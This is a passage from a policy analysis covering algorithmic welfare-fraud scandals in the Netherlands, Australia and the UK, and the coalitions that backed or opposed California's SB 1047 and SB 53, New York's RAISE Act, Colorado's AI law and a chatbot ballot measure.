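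The tax authority used risk scoring to help decide whom to investigate. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications, and staff reviewed the riskiest by hand but got no explanation of the score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory. However, investigators found many other families by looking into whole childminding agencies, and the debts were so large because of the law and officials' harsh reading of it. A fair model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it picked would still have faced ruinous bills.

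Two members of parliament pursued the case together: Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in the governing coalition, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, well to the left. They repeatedly asked ministers for documents and received incomplete answers. Much of the evidence came from Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the parents, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. Omtzigt's position mattered because ministers can more easily dismiss criticism as partisan when it comes from the opposition.

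Their alliance was unlikely in party terms, but on this issue both wanted the facts and compensation for the parents. They therefore don't fit the definition of a strange-bedfellow coalition very well, even though they disagreed about much else.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed the strict law and demanded tougher action on fraud. The courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so parents who sued had often lost.

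Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021, acknowledging responsibility. Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he led the next government. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full settlement.

### How Robodebt's averaging created debts

The Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and calculated debts using simple division, without machine learning. In that time the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

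Australian unemployment benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, while the tax office's records generally showed earnings over a year. The scheme compared the tax record with what the person had reported and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't answer, or couldn't find payslips from years before, it could spread the year's earnings evenly across the fortnights and treat the average as their actual earnings.

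Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100 (these rates are invented). A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims the full amount. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings are $1,000 a fortnight.

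| While she was claiming | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing but gets a bill for $5,850. A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming for 13 fortnights, really would owe that amount. His annual earnings are also $26,000, so the annual figure couldn't show which of them was in debt. Only fortnightly payslips could show that, and the scheme left the person to find them. Michigan's fraud system made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

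### Who built Robodebt and who stopped it

According to the official inquiry's report, as quoted on the blog northcoastvoices, staff at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme and put it to ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison in February 2015. Lawyers in Morrison's department had already advised that averaging would need a change in the law, but the cabinet proposal left that out.

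The opponents were mostly people who had received the bills, a volunteer campaign called Not My Debt, legal aid lawyers, welfare groups, journalists, and the Labor and Green parties. The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* credits the eventual remedy to a combination of activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. As in the SyRI case, the opponents broadly agreed on what they wanted, which was for the debts to be cancelled.

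Individual appeals had little effect on the scheme. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The government did not challenge the rulings in court, but it kept using averaging for everyone else, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Victoria Legal Aid. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024). Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized that June.

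Labor won the 2022 election and set up a royal commission, an inquiry with legal power to demand evidence. The commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents in response, and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, made 57 recommendations and referred individuals for civil and criminal prosecution in a sealed chapter.

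Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme conflicted with social security law, and Schneider stresses that this was known from the beginning in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Holmes also rejected Morrison's evidence about what officials had told him about averaging as untrue. Morrison disputed the findings against him.

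The 2020 settlement had included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and canceled debts. After the commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew, the class action's lawyers took it back to court. Labor, which had opposed the scheme, was by then in government, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### What British banks and campaigners asked for

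Britain's bank checks are meant to reduce benefit overpayments. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 percent of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Under a Conservative government, DWP (2024) argued for a power to get data from banks, because claimants' savings affect what they can receive and banks have records of those savings. That plan lapsed with the 2024 election, and the new Labour government brought back a revised version in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025.

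The DWP sends a bank an eligibility verification notice, which sets out criteria such as savings above a limit or signs of a long stay abroad. The bank searches accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, and reports those that match. It can disclose balances but not full statements, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026). The DWP promises in a factsheet that a human will take part in any decision affecting someone's benefit. Few firms do this work, since 97 percent of these payments go to 15 large banks, as the minister Sherlock wrote to a fellow peer.

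Daniel Cichocki of UK Finance, which represents the banks, told a Commons committee in February 2025 that it was "very supportive of the objectives of the Bill" (Hansard, 2025). He took no position on which benefits the checks should cover. He wanted clear criteria that would not change often, because banks have to build and test a system for each change. He also wanted the banks' investigators to concentrate on serious and organized crime.

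Some of UK Finance's other requests resembled those of a civil-liberties group. Cichocki noted that banks would have to share data on customers "who may not be suspected of any crime whatsoever", and thought the minister should formally attest that the checks were proportionate. His colleague Eric Leenders mentioned the mental strain on people who come under suspicion without cause. They wanted the independent reviewer of the power to be able to consider the banks' costs and unintended harm to vulnerable customers.

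The campaigners objected to the power itself. Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy group that wants to "roll back the surveillance state", submitted evidence to the same committee. It later called the bill an unprecedented system of mass financial surveillance in a briefing for the House of Lords. It also opposed other parts of the bill, including a power to ask a court to take away the driving licenses of people who owe benefit debts. Public Law Project's *Written Evidence* argued that the checks would infringe privacy, harm people wrongly identified as overpaid, and fall especially heavily on disabled people. It said the changes since the Conservative version did not solve these problems.

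The two sides came closest on Lords amendment 43, which would have extended the reviewer's work to whether the banks' costs were proportionate and whether claimants suffered unintended harm. UK Finance had requested almost exactly this in February. Big Brother Watch and the legal reform charity JUSTICE (2025) urged members of parliament to keep the amendment. On November 5 the government asked the Commons to reject it, in the debate published by Westminster Brief as *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*.

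The banks and the campaigners both asked for better oversight, and for some of the same reasons, but the banks did not join the campaigners in opposing the bill. Unlike bail companies, which depend on cash bail, the banks had no business that depended on leaving accounts unchecked. The bill's main drawbacks for them were compliance costs and possibly upset customers, and they could reduce both by negotiating over the details. Ministers on the committee thanked them for their engagement and promised more of it. Publicly fighting the bill alongside Big Brother Watch might have put that engagement at risk. It would also have set the banks against a government trying to reduce fraud, a goal they say they share.

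### The first bank notices

The harm from the checks will depend largely on what happens between a match and a decision. A balance can exceed the limit for innocent reasons. Siân Berry, a Green member of the committee, gave the example of disabled people whose direct payments for care build up in an account. Leenders answered that they could open a separate account, which puts the work on the claimant. Citizens Advice expected more innocent people to face investigations and asked that benefits continue until the DWP had established wrongdoing.

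Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used travel data to find people who seemed to have left the country while receiving child benefit, and suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59 percent of the claimants were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. About 14,000 eligible families had therefore had their payments stopped during the checks. The bank checks use different data, so their error rate could be much lower, but nobody has published it.

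The bank-checking sections took effect in early February 2026, two months after the act passed, under the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025). A consultation on the rules for using them ran until February 27, according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations*. In November the DWP confirmed that it had issued its first notice but would not name the bank, according to a written exchange between Snowden and Greenwood (2026), *Social Security Benefits*. Its reason, that fraudsters might adapt, was much like the one the Dutch government gave for hiding SyRI's indicators. Unlike the Dutch government, the DWP has published a code of practice and the broad criteria.

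Days later, the press reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit (Lynch, 2026, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*). This seems to have been a separate proposal. The day Lynch's article appeared, in a second exchange between Snowden and Greenwood, the DWP told Parliament that the existing checks were in a "test-and-learn phase" before wider use.

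### Alliances and automation afterwards

The SyRI claimants did not have to agree on a replacement, because the fraud investigators could carry on without it. Omtzigt and Leijten agreed that parents should get their money back, but that did not settle how to pay for childcare. Later governments planned to pay childcare providers directly, which would end the debts, but postponed the change. In Australia the remedy was mostly money. The lawyers and their clients had a reason to stay together until 2025 because they thought the first settlement was too small.

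The Dutch partnership did not outlast its members' time in parliament. Leijten left parliament in 2023. Omtzigt left the Christian Democrats in 2021, founded a party that won 20 seats in 2023, and quit politics in 2025. Labor's relationship with Robodebt's other opponents changed as soon as it took office, because it then ran the agencies they were criticizing and suing.

Dutch authorities returned to automation in a more regulated form. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a law on data sharing between public bodies and some private ones, aimed at organized crime and fraud. Privacy groups called it "Super SyRI". Amsterdam spent years building a welfare-fraud model intended to be fair, but dropped it after a trial, partly because its results were still biased.

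Australia continued to automate welfare decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the government had used an automated process to unlawfully cancel the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider each person's circumstances, but nobody had updated the system to match. The ban on averaging did not prevent this because it covered only that calculation. In Britain, the National Audit Office found that the DWP had one machine learning model in use in October 2025 and four more in development or testing, apart from the bank checks.

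### What an inquiry can establish that a court case cannot

When a government concedes or settles a lawsuit, as Australia's did in 2019 and 2020, it may never have to explain itself. The government cancelled the debts, but the public did not learn who had been warned that they were unlawful until the royal commission investigated.

An inquiry can also examine why other safeguards failed. Part of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) covers the lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the privacy regulator, none of whom stopped the scheme. The Dutch committee could criticize the courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule and its own parliament for writing it, while a judge hearing one family's appeal could hardly have done either.

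But an inquiry can't cancel a debt or strike down a law. The Hague court ended SyRI with a single judgment, whereas Holmes could only make recommendations and refer people to other authorities. Governments also decide whether to hold most inquiries, and Labor had an obvious interest in examining its opponents' scheme. This affects which failures get examined, but it doesn't make the findings wrong, since they rest on documents and sworn evidence.

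In Britain, an independent reviewer will report to Parliament each year from the start on whether the DWP and the banks follow the law and whether the checks find incorrect payments. Amendment 43 would have required the reports to cover harm to claimants as well. Without that requirement, the reviewer could count the overpayments caught and leave out the people wrongly investigated.

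## Who backed and opposed state AI laws, from the legislative record

Governments use bail scores, fraud models and bank checks on people. From 2024, several American states tried to regulate the companies that build or use AI, which gave those companies a direct reason to lobby. California's records are especially useful because they show which groups changed position between a 2024 bill to prevent AI catastrophes, which failed, and a weaker one that passed in 2025.

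### What SB 1047 would have required

Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. One of its sponsors noted that no public model was yet that large. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out the bill's main duties in its analysis that June.

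Before training a model, the developer would have to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify customers who bought enough of it to train such a model.

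The bill would have let the state fine a developer whose model caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first fine could have been as high as $100 million. The bill would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

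The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most of the opposition had organized. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that she had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

### Supporters with different reasons

The bill had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode Justice, a youth group, wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Economic Security Project cared at least as much about who controls computing power. When a later version became law, the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), mentioned CalCompute before the safety rules. These groups could agree on a bill without ranking its purposes in the same order, much as Sunstein described.

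The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it, Fortune (2024) reported. So did dozens of small AI companies, most of them far too small to have to comply.

Unions had less obvious reasons to support SB 1047. The California council of the SEIU, which had sponsored the 2017 bail bill, backed it early. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support in September, as did the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). Newsom had just signed two laws on digital copies of performers that directly protected actors' income. SB 1047 offered actors no comparable protection, so immediate financial interest doesn't easily explain their union's support.

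Elon Musk said in August that California should probably pass the bill, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI. Musk had called for AI regulation for years, but he was also suing OpenAI, a rival that opposed the bill, so his public support may have come from conviction, rivalry or both.

Some critics of the bill focused on its supporters' connections. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, a movement especially concerned with the risk of human extinction. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, answered a list of such supporters with "EA just doing EA things". In Semafor, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, accused the other side, technology companies and investors, of passing off their own interests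 as the public's.

### Opponents who wanted different things

The developers mainly argued that the federal government should set the rules. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It thought states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI.

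Business groups objected most to liability. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) gave the example of a developer whose model someone else retrains on data about chemical or nuclear weapons. It compared holding that developer liable to blaming an engine's designer for any dangerous car later built around it. The alert overstated the liability by describing it as automatic, when the bill's standard was reasonable care.

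Liability particularly concerned people who release open models, which anyone can download and change. Unlike developers of closed models, they can't watch how people use their models or cut off access. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all support open AI development, told Wiener that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing threshold would become obsolete. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm smaller developers already at a disadvantage to the technology giants, as quoted by Fortune (2024). Committee amendments in June had limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, which addressed one open-source objection but not the one about liability.

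The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), the digital-rights group that later sued over Medicare's AI pilot, had objected in March on behalf of users. It thought the focus on catastrophes drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and it feared that only the richest companies could comply. It also opposed requiring computing companies to collect their customers' personal information and hold it for the state.

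The Chamber of Commerce made several of these complaints in its alert. It objected to the identity checks on privacy grounds and, like the EFF, cited phishing emails to show how hard it is to define a dangerous model. But the EFF wanted a well-funded public alternative to the big companies, while the Chamber wanted to keep those companies free of the bill's duties. The two groups seem to have opposed the bill separately, since nothing in their letters suggests that they worked together.

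Other opponents did join forces. The R Street Institute and TechFreedom, which favor free markets, signed a letter asking for a veto with industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). They regretted that lawmakers had cut CalCompute, a government computing project, back to a feasibility study. This was an unusual complaint for free-market groups, but it helped them argue that nothing good was left in the bill.

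R Street had elsewhere described large AI companies as the "bootleggers" who would profit from safety rules. That account fits SB 1047 poorly because OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, although the Chamber of Progress argued that it would entrench the biggest developers. If the bill would have protected the two companies from competition, they evidently thought its drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

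Eight Democratic members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, although its author, Wiener, was also a Democrat. Nancy Pelosi opposed it too. Fortune noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and that her daughter might run against him, so Pelosi might have had more than one motive.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic, another frontier developer, initially offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic asked him to remove the proposed state regulator and the identity checks from the bill, and to allow penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

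In mid-August Wiener dropped the proposed regulator from the bill, along with much of the power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still objected that a state agency could set binding rules for auditors, the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm, the identity checks remained, companies had too little time to report incidents, and the whistleblower protections were open to abuse.

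The same amendments did not win over the Chamber of Commerce, which wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, or OpenAI, which wanted federal rules. Wiener could meet specific demands by changing the text, but he could satisfy groups that objected to any state law only by withdrawing the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data.

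### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to recommend rules for frontier AI. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the vetoed bill. Wiener based a new bill, Senate Bill 53, partly on the group's report. Li's role in the report made it harder for opponents to call the new bill uninformed.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report its risk assessments when it releases a new model. All developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not set a required level of safety for models. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion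 of damage, from a single incident.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed further concessions that Wiener made in the September 5, 2025 version of the bill. He dropped the independent audits planned to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. He also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

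| Group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, Economic Security Project | Sponsors | Sponsors |
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| EFF | Support if amended | No position listed |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then leaning in favor | Support |
| OpenAI | Oppose | No position listed |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
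| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |

Anthropic's change of position is the easiest to connect to the bill's text. SB 53 had no identity checks for cloud customers, allowed 15 days instead of 72 hours for most incident reports, and by September had no audit requirement and narrower whistleblower rules. These changes met most of the objections from 2024. Anthropic announced its support three days after the September amendments, and KQED described it as the first large AI company to back the bill. In its endorsement, the company favored disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier attempt (Anthropic). The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's support depended on the last concessions, because Wiener and the company could have settled the terms earlier.

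Anthropic also accepted less than it had called essential a year before. In its 2024 letter, it warned that with disclosure alone, companies could adopt very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval, so it wanted stronger incentives too, such as liability. SB 53 allows fines for companies that break their own plans, but a weak plan is easy to follow. In its letter of support, Anthropic made an argument that was both commercial and about safety. It said the law would create a "level playing field", since Anthropic and several rivals already published such plans and might otherwise feel pressure to cut back.

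The trade groups moved less. The Chamber of Commerce and its partners softened from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended", but they had done so by July, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They therefore probably softened because of what Wiener left out from the start, including the ban on releasing dangerous models and the threat of large fines. Their position did not change again after the September concessions, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond.

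Wiener raised the revenue threshold as a concession to opponents, and the Chamber then objected that the bill ignored risky models from small companies. The Chamber could cite Newsom's working group, which had advised against thresholds based on developer size, and it had already criticized SB 1047 for overlooking cheaper models. But it had also opposed SB 1047 partly because of the burden on startups, and covering small developers would have increased that burden.

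Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but on September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which also covers only large models. His stated reason for the veto therefore doesn't explain why he signed the later bill. SB 53 was a lighter law, he had advice from experts he had chosen, and the opposition was weaker. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, both spoke favorably of SB 53 after he signed it.

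Wiener did not visibly lose supporters by making concessions, whereas the 2018 rewrite of California's bail bill drove away the ACLU and several other sponsors. The difference seems to be that the bail amendments added detention powers that the reformers considered worse than existing law, while Wiener's amendments mostly removed duties. A safety group that wanted audits could be disappointed with SB 53 and still prefer it to no law.

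### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached Newsom. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, are Democrats. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 did until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. She signed it in December.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE after the changes |
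|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, repeat violation | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The supporters and critics of New York's law resembled those in California. Safety groups wanted enforceable duties, while technology trade groups and investors objected to the cost and to laws that varied by state. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version but said they would prefer a federal law. California had already imposed most of these duties on them, so New York's law added little cost.

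Opponents of New York's RAISE Act had a second chance to influence it because the governor can take months to decide on a bill and can sign it on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session. The public sees the text before and after this bargaining, but not what each side offered. The bill lost its largest fines at that stage, so a list of its supporters in June would be a poor guide to who shaped the law.

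### What lists of supporters leave out

California's lists of supporters and opponents are better than most, but counting the names on them is misleading. The Assembly committee's September list has 56 supporters of SB 53, but three are versions of Encode's name. The list of SB 1047's opponents includes the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members work in road safety and which probably had much less at stake than Meta. Meta is not on that list because it made its case in a separate letter.

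Two official lists from the same week also differ. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) left out Anthropic, which had announced its support the day before the list's date, and put groups willing to accept an amended bill under plain "opposition". The Assembly's lists show the software trade group BSA as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047 but "oppose" on the much milder SB 53. BSA may have hardened its position, or a clerk may have chosen a different heading.

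The EFF's position on SB 1047 best shows how the recorded labels can mislead. The EFF labeled its letter "support if amended", and the committee listed it that way. But it wanted to refocus the bill on CalCompute, which would have removed the safety rules entirely. Anthropic used the same label when it asked to keep most of those rules. A researcher who worked from the list alone would count the EFF as a likely ally of the bill's sponsors.

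Letters also don't show how hard a group worked. Signing one takes little effort, and a company can call the governor's office without leaving a public record. Lobbying filings help a little because they record spending. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used them to track Encode and the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of SB 53, in three Republican-controlled states.

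In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other in January 2026, the same month a Republican introduced a bill requiring AI safety plans. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who introduced a similar bill days later. The two groups also hired lobbyists in Tennessee before Republicans there introduced a bill.

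The article presents this as influence from the left, since both groups have staff or funding connected to Democrats. The filings support the claim that the groups coordinated, which they had done openly in California. They can't show that the donation produced Fiefia's bill, since the two may have worked together because they already agreed. The Secure AI Project said much of the interest came from the officials themselves. Finding Republican sponsors was the obvious approach for groups trying to build support in both parties, especially with the Trump administration opposed to state AI laws.

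### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was closer to the earlier disputes over benefits. It applied to AI systems that make a "consequential decision" about a person or are a substantial factor in one, regardless of the size of the model. The law listed decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services, but not bail.

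Companies that built or used such a system had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those that used one also had to assess its effects, tell people they were using it, and explain any decision that went against someone. That person could then correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. People in Arkansas and Idaho had gone to court to get such explanations. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it.

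Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat with a background in technology companies, signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He was also concerned about its cost to state and local government. Technology companies and startup investors called the law costly and vague. Many businesses that only bought AI software also objected, because the law made them responsible for systems they hadn't designed. Unions, consumer groups and civil-rights groups defended it.

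This coalition was broad but not unlikely, because its members all wanted lighter duties. Groups like those that had opposed California's bail algorithm as biased were on the other side in Colorado. Their positions were consistent, since the bail law would have required an algorithm and Colorado's law restrained algorithms. Civil-rights groups may join a campaign against a measure that introduces automated decisions, but they are unlikely to join one against a measure that limits them.

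The opponents disagreed about who should be liable when a system discriminates. Developers wanted the businesses using it to be responsible, and those businesses wanted developers to share the liability. Legislators failed to settle this in a special session in August 2025 and instead postponed the law to June 30, 2026, a delay the whole blocking coalition could accept.

In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law. His support for SB 1047 evidently did not extend to state AI regulation in general. In May, before the law had applied to anyone, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The replacement drops the required assessments and the general duty to prevent discrimination, but keeps notices, explanations, the right to correct data, and human review.

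Business groups fought Colorado's AI law even though it regulated high-risk uses. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of such uses, and Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed it. The business groups in the two states were mostly different, so this doesn't prove that SB 1047's critics were insincere, but it suggests that changing the target of an AI law won't by itself win over business.

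### OpenAI and Common Sense Media's ballot measure

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for parents and lobbies on children's safety, had supported SB 53. In late 2025 it was also fighting AI companies over chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Newsom vetoed a bill the group had written to restrict children's use of these chatbots, so the group proposed a ballot measure. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated a milder law Newsom had already signed. Under both measures, the one with more Yes votes would prevail, according to CalMatters. Critics called OpenAI's filing a maneuver to block stronger protections.

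On January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, stop chatbots from simulating romance with children, and submit to independent safety audits. The new text left out the nonprofit's original proposals to ban smartphones for students in schools, bar minors from any chatbot capable of sexually explicit talk, and create a private right of action, which would have let people sue companies themselves. Enforcement would now depend on the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

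Common Sense Media and OpenAI campaigned jointly for the chatbot measure, cooperating much more closely than bail reformers ever did with the bail industry. Their division of labor also resembled Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. Common Sense Media wrote the text and supplied a trusted name, while OpenAI supplied money. *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, a list from California's campaign-finance regulator, the FPPC, shows OpenAI as the measure's only contributor, at $10 million.

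The deal soon divided child-safety advocates. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California had supported SB 53 alongside Common Sense Media in September. They then sent lawmakers a letter opposing Common Sense Media's ballot measure, described in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The two groups objected that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover mental or emotional distress caused by a chatbot. They also argued that it would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections.

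John Bennett of CITED also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated without the groups and legislators it had been working with. He pointed out that if voters passed the measure, changing it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Steve Padilla, the Democratic senator behind the milder chatbot law, called the deal a significant breakthrough, but he too thought the legislature should handle the matter, because a constitutional amendment would be hard to update.

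The argument resembles the one between reformers over Proposition 25. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, presented the deal as getting him most of what he wanted, and saw the merged measure as a halfway point between existing law and his original proposal. The critics thought it might leave children with less protection than existing law. The two-thirds rule made the measure less attractive even to people who saw it as progress, because the rule reduced the chance of strengthening the law later.

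A deal with a regulated company doesn't always divide an advocate's allies. Anthropic's support for SB 53 caused no comparable split among safety groups, although Wiener had made large concessions by then. Wiener had negotiated over a public bill that his allies could read and try to amend, whereas Common Sense Media's allies first saw a finished text. A later legislature could also strengthen SB 53 by an ordinary majority. The cases differ in other ways too, including the companies involved, so comparing them can't show whether the content of the deal or the way Steyer reached it did more damage.

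OpenAI and Common Sense Media later shelved the measure and turned to the legislature, and it did not appear on the November 2026 ballot. Steyer had said in January that he would prefer to pass a law quickly and save the cost of a campaign. Going through the legislature also addressed the critics' complaint about the two-thirds rule and gave them a chance to object at public hearings. They would still have to persuade legislators to restore the right to sue.

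## Federal fights over state AI laws and a superintelligence ban

AI companies that dislike a state law can bargain over it in that state, as they did in California and New York, or ask the federal government to override it. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws. Unions, Christian conservatives, musicians and AI safety groups have opposed these attempts, and they only had to agree that states should keep their laws. Some of these opponents have since called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task), which requires them to agree on a new rule.

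### Ten years without state enforcement

House Republicans put the first attempt at preemption into a large budget bill. According to Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation*, the bill would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It defined automated decision systems as software that uses statistics, data analysis or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences or replaces a human decision. Pretrial risk assessment tools and many automated eligibility systems fit that definition. Idaho might have lost the power to enforce its law opening pretrial tools to inspection, although courts would have had to interpret the bill's exceptions.

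The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose No vote would have defeated it, later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted No because of it.

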